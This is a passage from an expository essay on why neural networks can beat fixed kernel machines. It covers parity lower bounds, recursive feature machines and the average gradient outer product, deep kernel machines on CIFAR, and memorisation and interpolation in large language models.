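1. A kernel machine's prediction is a weighted sum of n bumps, one for each training input. Whatever the weights, it lies in a space of functions with at most n dimensions. The inputs and the kernel determine this space, and the labels have no influence on it.
2. The 500,500 possible targets are all at right angles to one another, because the average product of any two of them over all inputs is zero.
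3. A space with n dimensions can't be close to many such functions. If each target has length 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto the space add up to at most n. On average, then, the space captures at most a fraction n/500,500 of a target.
4. The kernel treats the coordinates alike, so it favours no pair. The expected squared error for the true pair is therefore at least 1 − n/500,500.

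Always predicting zero gives a squared error of 1. With 100,000 training examples, no kernel machine of this kind can get below about 0.80 on average, whether it interpolates, uses a ridge penalty or stops early. If the label is the product of three coordinates, there are about 167 million possible targets and the limit rises to 0.9994. The argument also applies to models with fixed random features if the number of training examples is replaced by the number of features, so a small random-feature model fails even with unlimited data.

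A network can do better than a fixed kernel because training can adjust its first-layer weights to the labels. For example, a ReLU unit whose incoming weights are all equal and positive is active when more than half of the coordinates are +1. The first gradient step changes its weight on coordinate j in proportion to the average of y·xⱼ, where inputs that leave the unit inactive count as zero.

If the label is y = x₁x₂, then y·x₁ equals x₂. When most coordinates are +1, x₂ is slightly more likely to be +1, so the average is positive, about 0.0126. For an irrelevant coordinate such as x₃, the product y·x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, whose average is 999 times smaller. With 100,000 examples, random variation in each average is about 0.002, so the two relevant coordinates would usually stand out after one step. Once they do, two more ReLU units are enough to compute |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which equals x₁x₂.

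The number of examples needed for this first step grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, up to a logarithmic factor, while the number the kernel needs grows with the square. This calculation covers only one step and one unit, and a proof for a whole network has to control the rest of training. Daniely and Malach gave such a proof in 2020, showing that gradient descent on a two-layer network learns sparse parities under certain input distributions for which methods with fixed features are inefficient. A network in the tangent-kernel limit would have no such advantage, because its weights move too little for the first layer to single out any coordinate.

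The kernel's disadvantage depends on the assumption that the coordinates are independent and equally variable. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020), Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues showed that the disadvantage shrinks if the inputs vary most in the few directions that determine the label. A kernel based on distance then gives those directions more weight without having to learn which ones matter. The researchers suggested that images have some of this structure, which would help explain why kernels perform almost as well as networks on some image tasks and much worse on others.

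### Kernel machines that learn their features

Belkin's own group responded to this evidence by building feature learning into kernel machines. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, whose work appeared in *Science* in 2024, first looked for a simple description of what networks learn. If W holds the weights of a layer, the matrix WᵀW shows which combinations of inputs the layer amplifies. They proposed that in a trained network this matrix is proportional to the average gradient outer product,

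M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the gradient is with respect to the layer's input. (The tangent kernel uses gradients with respect to the weights.) A direction gets a large value in M if small changes along it strongly affect the prediction.

They tested this on 121 classification tasks with five-hidden-layer networks. The median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85, much higher than the correlation between the trained and initial weights. On four tasks using photographs of faces, the correlation for the first layer was at least 0.97. The proofs cover only special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time from zero. For ordinary training, the evidence is this correlation, which does not show that networks learn features by computing M.

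The matrix can still show which features a network relies on. One network detected lipstick with 91 per cent accuracy, but its largest gradients were around the eyes. When the researchers gave every test face the same person's lips, accuracy fell by only 3.7 points. Giving every face the same eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to slightly better than guessing. The network had learned to rely on features around the eyes, which worked on this dataset but would fail elsewhere.

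Since any differentiable predictor has gradients, a kernel machine can use the same matrix. The resulting algorithm, the recursive feature machine or RFM, works as follows:

1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, so that all inputs count equally.
2. Fit a kernel machine that measures the distance between x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). With a Laplace kernel, the first round is the same type of machine as in the 2018 experiments.
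3. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted function, and use it as the new M.
4. Return to step 2, and repeat for several rounds.

Suppose there are two input coordinates and the fitted function's gradient is (2, 0.1) at half of the training points and (2, −0.1) at the other half. M then has 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first coordinate counts as a distance of 2, while a difference of 1 in the second counts as only 0.1, so the second coordinate has little effect on the kernel. The first round uses an ordinary fixed kernel, so this works only if that round picks up enough signal for the gradients to be larger along the relevant inputs.

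Radhakrishnan and colleagues report that RFMs achieved the best results known at the time on two collections of tabular data (tables of measurements and categories, such as medical records), with more than 150 datasets in total. In 2025 Beaglehole, Holzmüller and colleagues introduced a successor, xRFM, which uses a tree to divide a large dataset into parts and fits RFMs to the parts. In their comparison with 31 other methods, xRFM performed best across 100 regression datasets and was competitive with the best across 200 classification datasets.

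In *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024) studied recursive feature machines with a linear predictor. They proved that this method generalises iteratively reweighted least squares, an established way to find solutions that use few variables. It also outperformed deep linear networks on sparse regression and on filling in missing matrix entries. Re-weighting by gradients can therefore be useful even without a nonlinear kernel.

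Tabular data suit a method that re-weights all inputs with one matrix, because they have no convolutional structure. For images, the newest close comparison uses a different kind of learned kernel. *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (Milsom, Anson and Aitchison, 2024) describes a model in which each layer contains a matrix of similarities between reference points. The model has no features or network weights of the usual kind, so training adjusts these matrices directly. It also adds random noise to them to limit overfitting.

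| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed kernel | 91.2 | – |
| Deep kernel machine | 94.5 | 75.3 |
| Network, trained with Adam or a variant | 94.6 | 74.1 |
| Network, trained with SGD | 95.4 | 79.4 |

The networks had the same architecture as the deep kernel machine, but Adlam and colleagues got the fixed-kernel result with a different one, so the 3.3-point improvement over it doesn't measure the effect of learning features alone. Milsom and colleagues say it is increasingly likely that fixed kernels perform worse than networks mainly because they don't learn representations. But the network trained with SGD still did better than the deep kernel machine, by four points on CIFAR-100, and each epoch took the kernel machine almost six times as long as the network trained with Adam.

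The RFM results count against the 2018 paper's thesis in one respect. Belkin and colleagues had conjectured that Gaussian and Laplace machines predict well because both measure similarity by distance alone, but the RFM improves on them by changing how it measures distance. A theory of those two kernels with fixed distances would not explain that improvement. The 2018 title called for understanding "kernel learning", meaning learning with a given kernel, and the later work shows that one also has to understand how to learn the kernel itself.

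Another part of the thesis still holds, in a stronger form. In each round, the RFM solves an ordinary kernel problem, so its solution can still be the smallest-norm exact fit, under a norm adapted to the data. Vyas and colleagues' experiment with final kernels suggests that a network's predictions can similarly be divided into a learned kernel and a standard fit. This division makes the theory of kernel interpolation relevant to networks once training has produced a suitable kernel. The theory doesn't explain how SGD finds that kernel. The average gradient outer product describes the outcome well in fully connected networks, but it hasn't yet been proven to be the mechanism.

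### Do large language models interpolate?

Researchers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous collection of text, usually in one or a few passes through the data. To fit the text exactly, the model would have to assign a probability of 1 to every next token. That is impossible when two documents begin with the same words and continue differently, just as no function can fit two different labels for the same input.

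Longer passages are mostly unique, so a model's capacity limits how much of them it can memorise. In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They measured this by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. When they trained on real text, memorisation of individual examples grew until the models reached capacity, then declined as the models relied more on general patterns. Double descent appeared around the point where the dataset exceeded the models' capacity.

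A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, has a capacity of only 0.18 bits per token. Even good models are typically left with a few bits of uncertainty per token, so such a model could store only a small part of what it fails to predict. Many current models train on far more text per parameter, which leaves even less capacity per token. Pretraining at these ratios is therefore far from interpolating the training data, although a model can still memorise some passages, especially ones that occur many times.

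Repeating a small dataset brings a model closer to an exact fit. Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied this in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), with a main dataset of 200 million tokens. Adding epochs or parameters eventually worsened predictions on new text. The best weight decay was about 30 times stronger than is standard, and with it, larger models kept improving. Averaging several independently trained models helped further. Regularisation mattered much more here than it had for the 2018 kernel machines.

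Kernel theory may apply better to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a small dataset for a particular task. Malladi and colleagues tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022). When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights often described the fine-tuning well. That kernel comes from training on a huge amount of text, whereas the kernel in Jacot and colleagues' theorem comes from random weights.

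*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists several recent projects that use recursive feature machines to monitor and steer AI models. The usefulness of these kernel machines as tools doesn't depend on whether the network being studied interpolates its training data or itself behaves like a kernel machine.
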